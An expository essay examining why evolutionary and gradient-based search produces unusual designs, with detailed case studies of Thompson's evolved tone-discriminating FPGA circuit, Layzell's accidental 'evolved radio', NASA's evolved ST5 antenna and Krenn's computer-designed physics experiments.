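# Unusual solutions found by evolved and learned systems: the wide-exploration explanation and its limits

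## The wide-exploration explanation and the terms it uses

Adrian Thompson's 1996 paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a circuit that tells a low tone from a high one. A computer program at the University of Sussex found the circuit by trial and error on a real chip. It worked less well when Thompson froze certain parts of the chip that had no wired connection to the circuit's output.

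Unusual solutions of this kind have since turned up in structural design, physics and game playing. A solution is unusual if it works by the stated measure and competent people in the field did not expect it or would not have designed it. A common explanation, the wide-exploration explanation, is that automated systems find such solutions by searching regions that people avoid or abandon. It combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

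### Search spaces, and two ways of searching them

The *search space* of a method is the set of all candidate solutions that it could in principle produce. If a design has n settings and each can take m values, there are mⁿ candidates. *Exploiting Genomic Knowledge in Optimising Molecular Breeding Programmes* uses this formula to explain why nobody can try them all. The search space grows very fast as the number of settings increases. A basil grower with three lighting settings and ten levels for each has 1,000 possible recipes, but with thirty settings there would be 10³⁰.

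A *genetic algorithm*, whose theory John Holland set out in 1975 according to *Ideometrics*, searches such a space with a *population* of candidates, each written as a string of symbols. For example, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, evolved a robot controller, a small circuit with 32 bits of memory that took echoes from two sonars and drove two motors to keep the robot away from walls. The memory alone has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible settings. A search could start with a few dozen random strings, each loaded into the robot for a test drive. A *fitness function* scores each drive, perhaps by how long the robot stays clear of the walls. *Selection* gives the better strings more offspring. In one scheme that Thompson, Harvey and Husbands recommend, the best string gets twice the average number of offspring, and the number falls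 linearly towards zero for the worst. *Mutation* then changes the copies at random, and they advise changing between one and five symbols per string. Most versions also splice together the strings of two parents. The cycle repeats, sometimes for thousands of generations.

Neural networks usually get their solutions by a different method, *gradient descent*. A network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and gradient descent changes them little by little in whichever direction most reduces the error on training data. Suppose there is a single weight w and the error is (w − 3)². The slope of the error is 2(w − 3), and each step subtracts a small fraction of the slope, say a tenth, from w. At w = 0 the slope is −6, so w moves to 0.6. There the slope is −4.8, so w moves to 1.08, and so on towards 3. Training a large network adjusts billions of weights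 at once, but the network has only one set of weights at any moment, so training follows one path.

Many solutions may score equally well, and a method's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one of them to another. For example, the line y = x and the curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). A method that returns the line has a bias towards straight lines. Genetic algorithms have biases too. Mutation keeps altering the population, so strings whose near neighbours also score well tend to persist better than high-scoring strings whose neighbours score poorly. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands report that under some settings evolved solutions were on average 10% less sensitive to single mutations than equivalent ones found by exhaustive search, although the fitness function did not reward this robustness.

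The line and the curve give different values on new data. At x = 3, the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. *Generalisation* is how well a solution works on cases like this one, which were not used to select or train it. A *distribution shift* is a change in conditions between training and use. Thompson tested his circuit's generalisation when he fed it tones of other frequencies, and he produced a distribution shift when he heated the chip.

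### The explanation as an argument

Set out in steps, the wide-exploration explanation runs as follows.

1. People search only part of the space of possible solutions.
2. Automated search covers more of that space.
3. Some good solutions lie in the part that people leave out.
4. Therefore automated search returns solutions that look strange to people.

The first premise is well supported. People who do creative work for a living mostly inherit a style of thinking from their culture and search within it, according to *Manufacturing Magic and Computational Creativity*, a paper on the design of magic tricks. Engineers have further reasons to search narrowly. They divide a complex system into modules with few links between them, so that each is simple enough to tackle separately, but this excludes every system that can't be divided that way. Digital designers also treat transistors as switches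 that are either on or off. Real transistors have voltages in between, and designers add clocks and other controls to keep those voltages from affecting the result. This approach excludes from the start any circuit that uses the in-between voltages.

Premise 2 is stronger than the conclusion needs. A search that covered far less ground than people have, but started somewhere else, would also find strange solutions. Premise 3 is too weak. If good solutions are just as plentiful and easy to reach in familiar territory, the search could end there and return a design an engineer would have produced. For strange results to be likely, the unfamiliar solutions have to be more numerous or easier for the method to find. That depends partly on the method's inductive bias, a factor missing from the argument.

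The classic version of the explanation, given by Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) in *Explorations in design space*, is more careful. They put forward three hypotheses about electronic circuits. The first is that conventional design methods work within constrained regions of the design space and never consider most of it. The second is that evolutionary algorithms, which include genetic algorithms, can explore some of the regions beyond and so might find better designs there. The third is that evolutionary algorithms can in practice produce designs that conventional methods can't reach and that are in some sense better. After experiments with a robot controller and a tone circuit, they judged the first two hypotheses true and called the third "a good working one", because they thought useful and radically unconventional circuits were in sight.

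"Can explore some of the regions" is a claim about what is possible, so one example is enough to establish it. Sipper (2000) quoted this claim in *A Success Story or an Old Wives' Tale?* while arguing that one success in a thousand runs is good enough for a wholly new kind of object. That seems a fair standard for invention, but it is much too lenient for an explanation, because a single success is weak evidence about what evolutionary search usually returns.

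In *Surprise in Design*, Pablo Funes attributed the difference to culture. He evolved Lego structures using a system that had no expert rules for dividing a task into subtasks. It relied on the rules of physics, which, unlike the rules of design, people did not invent, so he thought our culture had less influence on where the search went. He said the results had an alien look. Two other researchers, Ronald and Sipper, wrote of being "totally and utterly taken aback" and remarked that the structures lacked the familiar appearance that helps people trust classic engineering. Funes found this encouraging, because people trust their lives to aeroplanes, which at first glance seem incapable of flight.

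This version is a claim about bias. When the human designer's preferences are removed, the method's own biases steer the search, regardless of how much of the space the algorithm visits. Strange solutions can also arise within an established field. Sipper gave the evolution of bridges, citing work by Funes and Pollack, as an example of work inside an engineering paradigm with an existing body of good practice.

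### Hill climbing and the trouble with neural networks

The explanation fits neural networks badly. Miikkulainen (2021), in *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation*, argued that the main power of AI lies in creating new solutions, and that population-based search suits this work because it explores many areas of the space at once. He classed human design, deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) as hill climbing. *Reinforcement Learning for Central Pattern Generation in Dynamical Recurrent Neural Networks* describes the simplest kind of hill climber, which takes a random step, keeps it if the result is at least as good as before, and otherwise tries another direction. Gradient descent calculates each step instead of choosing it at random, and it reduces an error instead of raising a score, but it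 also improves a single candidate from its current position.

If Miikkulainen is right, premise 2 fails for every network trained by gradient descent. These networks would search narrowly, as human engineers do, so wide exploration could not explain any odd solution they find.

A case from physics shows that stepwise improvement can produce very odd designs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes how Mario Krenn's group designs quantum-optics experiments by computer. The group built one very general graph to represent all possible experiments of a given size. They wrote a function for the difference between the graph's output and the quantum state they wanted, then repeatedly adjusted the graph to reduce that difference to zero. When a student applied the method to entanglement swapping, a procedure that links two particles with no shared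 past, the layout looked nothing like the one Anton Zeilinger had devised in 1993. Krenn was convinced that it must be wrong. It was simpler than Zeilinger's, and in December 2024 a team in China built it and confirmed that it worked. The physicists had set up a wide *space* of possible experiments, but they searched it through a series of corrections to one graph. People who speak of wide exploration often fail to distinguish a wide space from a wide search.

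Population search also involves hill climbing. People often equate evolutionary adaptation itself with hill climbing, as *Natural Induction* notes, although the details of selection probably matter too. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands argue that any finite population in an open-ended space spans only a narrow region. With very little mutation, the population climbs the nearest hill and stays there, and with too much, it scatters and the search becomes random. At rates in between, some members wander along ridges of equal or slightly lower fitness and may reach a hill that a strict climber would have missed. A population can therefore move beyond the nearest hill, but this isn't guaranteed, and how far it moves in practice has to be measured.

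### Abandoned regions and inaccessible ones

Miikkulainen's own example of search without human bias was a study of basil, *Flavor-cyber-agriculture*, on which he was one of the senior authors. Johnson, Meyerson and colleagues used a computer model to propose lighting recipes and reported that light for 24 hours a day produced the most flavour compounds. One of the team told MIT News that nobody could have discovered this any other way. The editors of *PLOS ONE* retracted the study in October 2021, citing too small a dataset, too few replicates and incomplete reporting of the methods. Five of the six authors, including Miikkulainen, stood by the findings.

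Researchers had already studied basil under continuous light. Brindisi and Simon (2023), in *Preharvest and postharvest techniques that optimize the shelf life of fresh basil*, cite earlier work on it, including a paper from 2009. Continuous light increases compounds associated with flavour, but it also stunts the plants, yellows them and kills leaf tissue. The score that guided the computer's search counted only the aroma compounds.

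Round-the-clock light for basil may therefore be an *abandoned region*, a part of the search space that people could enter but dismissed or gave up on. A case that turned out better comes from LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Rana Adhikari, who had led the optimisation of its detectors, used Krenn's software to look for improvements and got a design with an extra three-kilometre ring for circulating the light. He told Quanta Magazine that he would have dismissed the design as ridiculous if a student had proposed it. His team spent months working out why it was effective and concluded that it probably drew on theoretical principles that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but no one had pursued experimentally. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive if the idea had been available during its construction.

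An *inaccessible region* is a part of the space where people cannot work with the methods they have. Thompson wrote that an engineer designing the tone circuit on paper would need coupled differential equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it, and would have to consider them at every stage. That is not practical. The genetic algorithm did not need to solve those equations, because the equipment loaded each candidate circuit onto the chip and measured its output.

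In an abandoned region, the machine's advantage is that it keeps searching or lacks a prejudice that people have, and a persistent graduate student might have found the same solution. Its advantage in an inaccessible region is that it can evaluate candidates without anyone first understanding them, which is why an engineer with pencil and paper, however open-minded, would not have arrived at Thompson's circuit.

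### What to ask of each case

Whether the explanation fits a particular case depends partly on how much of the space the system visited, which bears on premise 2 and can't be inferred from the size of the space. It also depends on what people had done in the region where the solution lay. They may have tried it and abandoned it, overlooked it, or had no means of working there. The basil study shows that the discoverers' own account of this may be unreliable.

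The third question is what happened to the solution outside the conditions that selected it. Premise 3 is about *good* solutions, and a high score does not always indicate one. A *test exploit* scores well because of a flaw in the test, without doing what the testers meant to measure. One commenter in an online discussion, *Surprising examples of non-human optimization*, had the impression that many chips optimised in a simulator did badly in the real world, some because they had relied on bugs in the simulator and others because they were too fragile. The commenter gave no data.

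The claim that a strange-looking solution will also behave strangely in new conditions needs separate evidence. A solution is strange relative to the expectations of the people looking at it, and those expectations don't determine how it will handle new cases. Krenn's entanglement design astonished him and then worked as intended on the bench. The straight line through three points is a familiar solution, but it is wrong if the next point is (3, 9). To infer strange behaviour from a strange appearance, we need some knowledge of the mechanism, in particular whether the solution relies on a feature of the selecting conditions that may be missing elsewhere. For the tone circuit, we know that its only means of keeping time was the natural behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature.

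Still, Ronald and Sipper's unease was about more than looks. An evolved bridge lacks a familiar design's long record of similar bridges that stayed up, so an engineer has less to go on and cannot tell from its appearance alone whether it will hold.

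## The circuit that told two tones apart

Thompson gave his genetic algorithm a small task and few resources. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones and 0 volts for the other. The tones were square waves, which jump between a high and a low voltage, at 1 kHz and 10 kHz (1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second). Thompson could imagine such a circuit decoding data sent over a telephone line, but he meant it as a first step towards pattern recognition rather than a product.

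The job is easy with ordinary parts. A digital designer would include a clock and count its ticks between one wave peak and the next. The slow tone would give ten times as many ticks as the fast one, as Davidson (1997) points out in *Creatures from primordial silicon*. A resistor and a capacitor outside the chip would also work, because the capacitor takes a known time to charge. Thompson ruled out both. His circuit had 100 small cells, each passing on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slow tone lasts a millisecond, some 200,000 times as long. Many people thought such a circuit could not tell the tones apart.

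### The chip, the strings and the score

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, whose wiring and logic the user can change by loading a string of bits. The model, the Xilinx XC6216, had 4,096 cells in a square grid, and Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell can take in signals from its four neighbours, combine them by a simple logical rule such as AND, and send out the result. It can also pass a neighbour's signal straight through. Eighteen bits configure each cell, so 1,800 bits describe a whole circuit. No string of bits could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any string, whether or not the circuit made sense to an engineer.

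The run began with 50 random strings. The best string in each generation passed unchanged into the next, and offspring filled the other 49 places. On average, the top-ranked string had twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. Parents had a 70% chance of exchanging parts of their strings, and mutation then flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

To score a string, the equipment reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in an order that it shuffled every time. An integrator, a circuit that adds up voltage over time, measured the output during each burst. If iₜ is the reading for burst t, S₁ is the set of 1 kHz bursts and S₁₀ is the set of 10 kHz bursts, then

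fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ · Σ iₜ (for t in S₁) − k₂ · Σ iₜ (for t in S₁₀) |

with k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. In words, the score measures the gap between the average output for the slow tone and the average output for the fast one. The vertical bars discard the sign, so it does not matter which tone gets the high voltage.

The two constants differ by less than 1%, but the difference was important. Thompson chose them by experiment so that a circuit that merely wired its input to its output would score zero. With both constants set to 1, small quirks in the measurement gave these useless circuits some credit, and the search got stuck on them. Earlier experiments had failed because the score registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, which left no path of small improvements. An exhaustive search would eventually reach the good circuits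 whatever the bad ones scored, but Thompson's search needed a score that rewarded small improvements, and he had to design it himself.

### Five thousand generations

The best of the 50 random circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever its input, and only noise lifted its score above zero. By generation 220, the best circuit copied its input to its output, with an added ripple faster than the chip's logic can switch. By generation 650, it mostly held its output high for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz one. At generation 1,100, the output stayed almost perfectly at 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone.

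Instead the neat response disappeared. At generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for the slow tone and mostly low for the fast one, with very odd waveforms. The score kept rising, but Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would still "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells are logic gates, each a small group of transistors with high amplification. A gate behaves as a clean switch only if the designer follows certain rules, and following them did not count toward the score.

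By generation 2,800 the outputs had swapped, low for the slow tone and high for the fast one, and the only remaining fault was some rapid flickering. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson continued the run to generation 5,000 and saw no further change. The experiment took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent playing tones, while he worked on another project. Davidson reports that with more evolution the circuit could also distinguish the spoken words "go" and "stop".

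### Thirty-two cells or thirty-seven

The finished circuit was full of feedback loops and had no recognisable modules. To find out which parts the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path through wires and cells that led to the output. About half of the circuit was not on any of these paths. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, froze its output at 0 or 1 and tested the circuit again. If performance dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell frozen and went on to another. Some cells had effects too slight for the program to detect one at a time, so he checked those by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change.

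Only 32 cells were necessary. A few of these had no wired path to the output, but the circuit got worse when Thompson froze them. Freezing one in the top left corner had a small effect, such as stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Freezing the function of another at the bottom right severely impaired the circuit, although the function's result wasn't passed to any other cell. He suspected that these cells influenced their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

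Popular accounts sometimes give the number of cells as 37, including Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), which describes five of them as disconnected. The figure seems to go back to Davidson's article, which lists 32 essential cells and "a further five" with no route to the output. But Thompson's 32 are the cells he could not freeze without harm, and his diagram of them includes the grey ones, so the figure of 37 probably comes from counting the five twice. *On the Origin of Circuits* also reports that the chip could no longer tell the tones apart when Thompson disabled any one of the five. By his own account, most of the five had a much smaller effect.

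By either count, the circuit was small. Davidson estimated that it used less than a tenth of the components a human designer would have needed. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim a significant saving in silicon, but added that "genius designers" could always challenge such claims.

### What happens during a pulse

Thompson told Davidson in 1997 that he did not have the faintest idea how the circuit worked. He guessed that the feedback loops produced delayed copies of the signal, which then interfered with the original. He and his colleague Paul Layzell later ran tests, described in 1999, that count against this guess.

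They began by treating every cell as an ordinary logic gate and drawing the logic diagram, which had three parts, A, B and C. Parts A and B contain loops, through which a signal can travel back to affect its own source. When the input is high, a chain of gates breaks all of these loops. For instance, an AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 regardless of its other input. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, A and B settle into a fixed state and stay there until the input goes low. Part C is a small loop that holds the output steady.

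The output changes only when the input falls. Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit responds correctly even to a single pulse. The output settles low after a 500-microsecond pulse, the length of the high half of a 1 kHz cycle, and high after a 50-microsecond pulse. In both cases it settles within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. So something in the chip must record how long the pulse lasted, although the circuit is static from a few tens of nanoseconds after the pulse starts until the pulse ends.

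They found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to a pin one at a time, including at least one from each loop, and saw no activity. They also designed a detector, using two of the chip's cells, in case very brief pulses were circulating unseen, and it detected none.

They also tried to reproduce the circuit in a digital simulation, with many different delays and stray capacitances, and in a copy built from separate small chips. Neither told the tones apart. In the records of the run, they found the first ancestor that reacted to frequency at all. After each pulse it oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length, whereas its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The mutations between the two did not alter the logic diagram, but changed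 such things as where a cell took an input that it did not use.

Thompson and Layzell could explain much of the circuit from this evidence. Part A begins to oscillate when a pulse ends, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady output. The delays on the connections out of part A are crucial, and the grey cells all lie on or beside those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip.

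They could not identify the timing mechanism that leaves part A in a different state after a long pulse. They ruled out hidden activity in the circuit and heating of the chip by its own current, and guessed that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

Even this partial understanding gave Thompson and Layzell some reason to trust the circuit, which partly addresses the unease that Ronald and Sipper felt about evolved designs. A circuit with feedback and no clock may run normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, and a five-second test would not reveal this risk. But each high half-cycle of the input forces this circuit back to the same logical state, so Thompson and Layzell judged such a failure highly unlikely.

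### How much of the space the search covered

A population of 50 over 5,000 generations allows at most 250,000 evaluations. There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁵⁴², so the search tried fewer than one in 10⁵³⁶. Many strings describe circuits that behave identically, so there are fewer distinct designs than strings. But the 32 necessary cells alone, at 18 bits each, have 2⁵⁷⁶ possible settings, or about 10¹⁷³, and 250,000 trials are a negligible share of those too.

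The trials also lay close together. The 50 random strings of the first generation were widely scattered, since two random strings of 1,800 bits differ in about 900 places, but the descendants of a few successful strings soon crowded out the rest. Harvey and Thompson (1996), in *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way*, found the population genetically highly converged, meaning that its members were closely related and had similar strings. According to Thompson, this convergence came before the score began to rise. Nearly all the progress therefore came after convergence, whereas in the usual account of genetic algorithms, as Thompson and colleagues summarise it, convergence marks the end of the search. In that account, the population starts as a coarse sample of the whole space and then closes in on the promising parts.

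Harvey and Thompson found that the converged population travelled far through the space of strings, and they suggested that neutral paths may have been crucial to the success of the run. A *neutral path* is a series of mutations that leave fitness unchanged. Thompson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a string of two bits that scores 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. From 00, no single mutation improves the score, so a search that accepted only improvements would stay there. A search that also accepted neutral mutations could move to 01, and from there one more mutation reaches 11.

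Much of the tone circuit's string could change in this way. Mutations can freely rewrite the bits of a cell that doesn't affect the output, and a later mutation may then connect the altered cell to the rest of the circuit. Raman and Wagner (2010), in *The evolvability of programmable hardware*, describe a counterpart in biology, where a great many amino acid sequences can fold into the same protein structure and the genotypes behind a single trait form vast connected networks. However, neutral mutations can be hard to recognise. The mutations that were decisive in producing the first frequency-sensitive circuit on the chip would have looked neutral to anyone who had only the logic diagram.

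The search was therefore not thorough. At any moment, the population consisted of about fifty similar circuits in one small region of the search space. That region moved a long way over thousands of generations, but a population can end up hundreds of bits from where it started and still have sampled almost none of the space on either side of its route.

Thompson and colleagues give a reason why poor coverage may do little harm. In a space with very many dimensions, neutral paths can run through vast areas, so a population is less likely to get stuck than a picture of hills and valleys suggests, and it may be able to reach good regions from most starting points. If that was true of the tone circuit, the run succeeded because workable circuits were easy to reach from almost anywhere, and a second run might have found quite a different one. A single run can't establish this, but it does show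 that a search can find a very strange design after sampling an extremely small part of the space, so a design's strangeness is weaker evidence that the search was broad.

### Why engineers do not work there

The circuit was still of a kind that engineers do not design. Thompson's explanation is that engineers use modules and clocks to keep a circuit's behaviour simple enough to calculate on paper, which does not depend on any lack of imagination. They divide a system at several levels, treating each finished module as a single part at the next level up.

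A clock gives the transistors time to settle fully high or fully low before their inputs change again. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, describe such simplification as a way to make the search space manageable, since designers can work in a space with fewer dimensions where they are skilled.

Thompson imposed none of these restrictions. His strings allowed loops anywhere and did not favour modules. Circuits with these features were inaccessible to people, and there is no sign that anyone had tried them and given up. In a later analysis, he and Layzell could not say how the finished circuit measured time, even with instruments attached to it, so it is hard to see how anyone could have planned it.

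People had already worked on related designs, though. Thompson names Grey Walter, whose robot "tortoises" of 1949 produced sophisticated behaviour from very few components by letting them interact freely, and Carver Mead, who built artificial neural circuits around what semiconductor structures naturally do. Engineers can use the natural behaviour of their materials when they understand the part they need, but the tone circuit relies on behaviour that nobody has identified.

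### Other tones, temperatures and pieces of silicon

Selection had used only two frequencies, but the finished circuit, though very strange, also responded to new tones as a sensible engineer would have wanted. Thompson tested it on other frequencies between 0.625 and 31.25 kHz. With the chip at 31.2°C, in the middle of the temperature range during the run, the output was a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. Between those limits it flickered, spending more time at 0 volts as the frequency fell. The score had rewarded neither this behavior nor the circuit's correct response to single pulses.

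The circuit coped less well with heat and cold. Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb near it, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. In the warm chip, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. The heat had therefore moved the upper limit from 4.5 kHz to somewhere above 10 kHz. In the cool chip, the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about 10 degrees in which it had evolved, and Thompson thought nobody could reasonably expect more. By Davidson's figures, a conventional microprocessor works from −20°C to 80°C.

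Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 block of the same chip. The string that had been best lost about 7% of its fitness there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, which took about seven hours at five seconds per trial, performance was perfect again. When he moved the new population back to the original corner, the best string again got worse, and another in the population worked perfectly. Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

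What is known of the mechanism explains these mixed results. The circuit times each pulse against some physical process in the silicon. A new tone changes only the length of the pulse, so the same process can still measure it. Heat changes the speed of the process, and moving the circuit to other silicon may too, because delays and capacitances differ slightly from place to place.

### Selecting for robustness

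Thompson proposed to deal with the problem by scoring every circuit on about ten nominally identical chips at once, taken from different production batches, held at different temperatures and run at varying supply voltages. A circuit that relied on a peculiarity of one chip would score worse on the others. The chips could run in parallel, so evolution would take no longer. He did not promise that this would work, because no set of tests can cover every combination of conditions, but he thought that selection could make it easier for evolution to generalise than to specialise. If it failed, he told Davidson, he would add a clock to the available parts without specifying its purpose and see how the evolved circuits used it.

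He pursued the plan in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), using equipment he named the Evolvatron to expose candidate circuits to a range of controlled conditions while they evolved. Thompson and Layzell returned to the subject in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

By then the research was losing its main tool, the Xilinx XC6200 series. These were the only chips of their kind with a published format for the configuration bits. Xilinx discontinued them, and manufacturers began to encrypt the format. Without a known format, nobody could evolve circuits at this level. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, blame this loss for the long gap in research that followed, although the literature they cite also mentions slow testing and the difficulty of moving on to larger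 problems. They could restart the work because two programmers had worked out the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

The new chip allowed far more configurations than Thompson's, but the researchers excluded most of them. Each of the 96 blocks they used has 864 configuration bits, nearly 83,000 in all, which they judged too many to search in a reasonable time. They therefore allowed connections only between neighbouring blocks and limited each block to two inputs and a single logical function. Random circuits usually scored zero, so they first sampled a few dozen to find one with a nonzero score, and bred the starting population from it.

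Before evolving an oscillator, Whitley and colleagues built one by hand, a chain of blocks that the signal passes through in turn, and loaded it into four chips of the same model. It ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. So a human design also varies from chip to chip when only the natural delays of the silicon set its frequency. The evolved oscillator was much more sensitive. On the chip where it had evolved, it produced pulses at roughly the target rate, though it wandered by up to 100 Hz. On two of three other chips it gave no output, and on the third it ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. When the original chip was heated to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and normal behaviour returned once the chip had cooled. After refrigeration at 7°C, the chip gave no output for several minutes, until it had warmed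 up.

These failures are far worse than any Thompson saw in the tone circuit, but the comparison is unfair. The oscillator evolved for only 100 generations, was unsteady even on its own chip, and was exposed to a wider range of temperatures. Whitley and colleagues were also trying to re-evolve the tone circuit on the new chips, which takes much longer.

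## The evolved radio and the spacecraft antenna

In about 2001, Paul Layzell, who had helped Thompson analyse the tone circuit, was evolving oscillators from ordinary transistors. Some of his high-scoring circuits did not oscillate. They seem to have picked up radio waves from computers in the room and amplified them. In March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites, each with an antenna that a genetic algorithm had designed. The antennas looked like badly bent paper clips and worked throughout the mission.

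### An oscillator without capacitors

An oscillator produces a voltage that rises and falls at a steady rate, which engineers usually set with a resistor and a capacitor. Low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors. The genetic algorithm could connect ten transistors in any combination through a board of electronic switches. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) reports about 1,500 switches, which allow some 10⁴⁵¹ settings. A computer could set them all in less than a millisecond, so, like Thompson's equipment, it built and measured each circuit the algorithm generated in hardware.

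The score was

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz, and
fitness = a otherwise.

Here a is the strength of the output and f is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies are f_min and f_max, and k converts frequency to volts so that the 25 kHz target becomes 3. Apart from strength, a steady 25 kHz signal scores 3, a steady 20 kHz signal scores 2.4, and a signal that averages 25 kHz but varies between 20 and 30 kHz scores 2.

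A network of transistors oscillates only at precise operating voltages, which a random circuit is very unlikely to have, and Layzell's preliminary runs failed when he rewarded only oscillation. He therefore included the term a, which gave credit for any output, even noise, to get the search started. He set the 60 Hz limit to avoid rewarding circuits for picking up the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity.

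Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. The automatic measurement lasted only two milliseconds, and the signals had been stable enough over that time to pass as oscillation.

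To receive radio waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks of the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch, with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, provided the input. Bird and Layzell confirmed the high resistance by observing that the output voltage of one of these circuits rose when someone held a hand near it and fell again if the person touched earth. They attribute the signal to nearby PCs, but the evidence for this is weaker because they report no trial with the PCs switched off.

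Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a single circuit that "cheated", and quotes Layzell comparing his reaction to smiling at a child's original solution to a common problem. The radio is a test exploit because it scored as an oscillator without oscillating.

### Oscilloscopes, soldering irons and switches

Some circuits that did what Layzell wanted also depended on their surroundings. In earlier experiments, he had found circuits that worked only with the oscilloscope plugged in, because they used it as a path to zero volts. Such a circuit worked in simulation when he put a resistor in place of the oscilloscope.

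Some evolved oscillators ran until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and then stopped. Reloading them from the computer started them again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that this order left behind some electric charge that the circuit needed. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the oscillators' frequency by as much as 30%.

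Bird and Layzell do not report testing the evolved radio outside the laboratory, though retellings often imply that it was moved and stopped working. It would almost certainly fail where nobody is transmitting, because a receiver would have nothing to amplify there. But the circuit was already useless as an oscillator on the bench where it evolved.

### Bending a wire by program

Each Space Technology 5 satellite weighed about 25 kilograms, was about 50 centimetres across, and needed two antennas, one on its top and one on its bottom. New Mexico State University's Physical Science Laboratory, which had the contract to supply them, designed a *quadrifilar helix*, four wires wound in a spiral. A group at NASA's Ames Research Center worked on the same problem independently. Lohn, Linden and colleagues describe the group's first attempt in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's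 Space Technology 5 Mission* (2003).

The antenna had to radiate at least as strongly as an ideal antenna that sends equally in all directions, a level written as 0 dBic. It had to do this all the way round the satellite, at every angle between 40° and 80° from straight up. It also had to match its transmission line well enough that little of the signal was reflected. Engineers measure reflection by the *standing wave ratio*, the highest voltage along the line divided by the lowest, which is 1 when nothing is reflected. The limits were 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and 1.5 at the receiving frequency.

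The team ran two genetic algorithms. In one, each candidate was a small program for drawing a wire in space. The command *forward* added a straight piece of a given length and thickness, and three *rotate* commands changed the direction of the next piece. The program could also split, which made the wire branch. Each program described only one arm, and the software made three copies and placed all four arms around a central axis. In the other algorithm, the wire could not branch, and each candidate was a list of the coordinates of each bend, 12 numbers for an arm of four segments. The program for the best branching design contained runs of up to a dozen rotations where two would have been enough.

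For the branching designs, the score was a product of three terms, and lower was better:

F = reflection × gain × outlier.

The reflection term rose steeply when the standing wave ratio exceeded 1.15 in transmission or 1.25 in reception, thresholds somewhat stricter than the official limits, and it did not reward reductions below 1.1. For the gain term, the software sampled the radiated strength every 5° and added a penalty wherever it was below 0.5 dBic. This was half a decibel more than the mission required, to leave room for errors in the simulation. The outlier term counted the directions in which the antenna missed the mission's actual requirement.

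The team simulated each design with NEC4, a standard program for calculating the fields of wire antennas. The satellite is 13 to 15 wavelengths across at these frequencies, so simulating all of it for every candidate would have taken too long. During evolution, the team instead modelled each antenna on an infinite sheet of metal. They then re-analysed the good designs on a sheet with the size and shape of the satellite's top.

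To simulate bad workmanship, the software evaluated each branching design several times with small random errors in the joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. This resembles Thompson's plan to score a circuit on ten different chips at once. Lohn and colleagues noticed that antennas evolved with these errors also tended to work over a broader range of frequencies, a benefit they had not asked for.

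Accounts of how many designs the software tried are imprecise. Jason Lohn, who led the project, said in a NASA release carried by SpaceNews that the software examined "millions of potential antenna designs", and that the first design took about ten hours on a network of PCs. An earlier NASA page gives "hundreds of thousands or even millions" over a few months. The unbranched algorithm kept half of its 50 candidates in each generation and ran for at most 100 generations, so a single run tried at most about 2,500 new designs.

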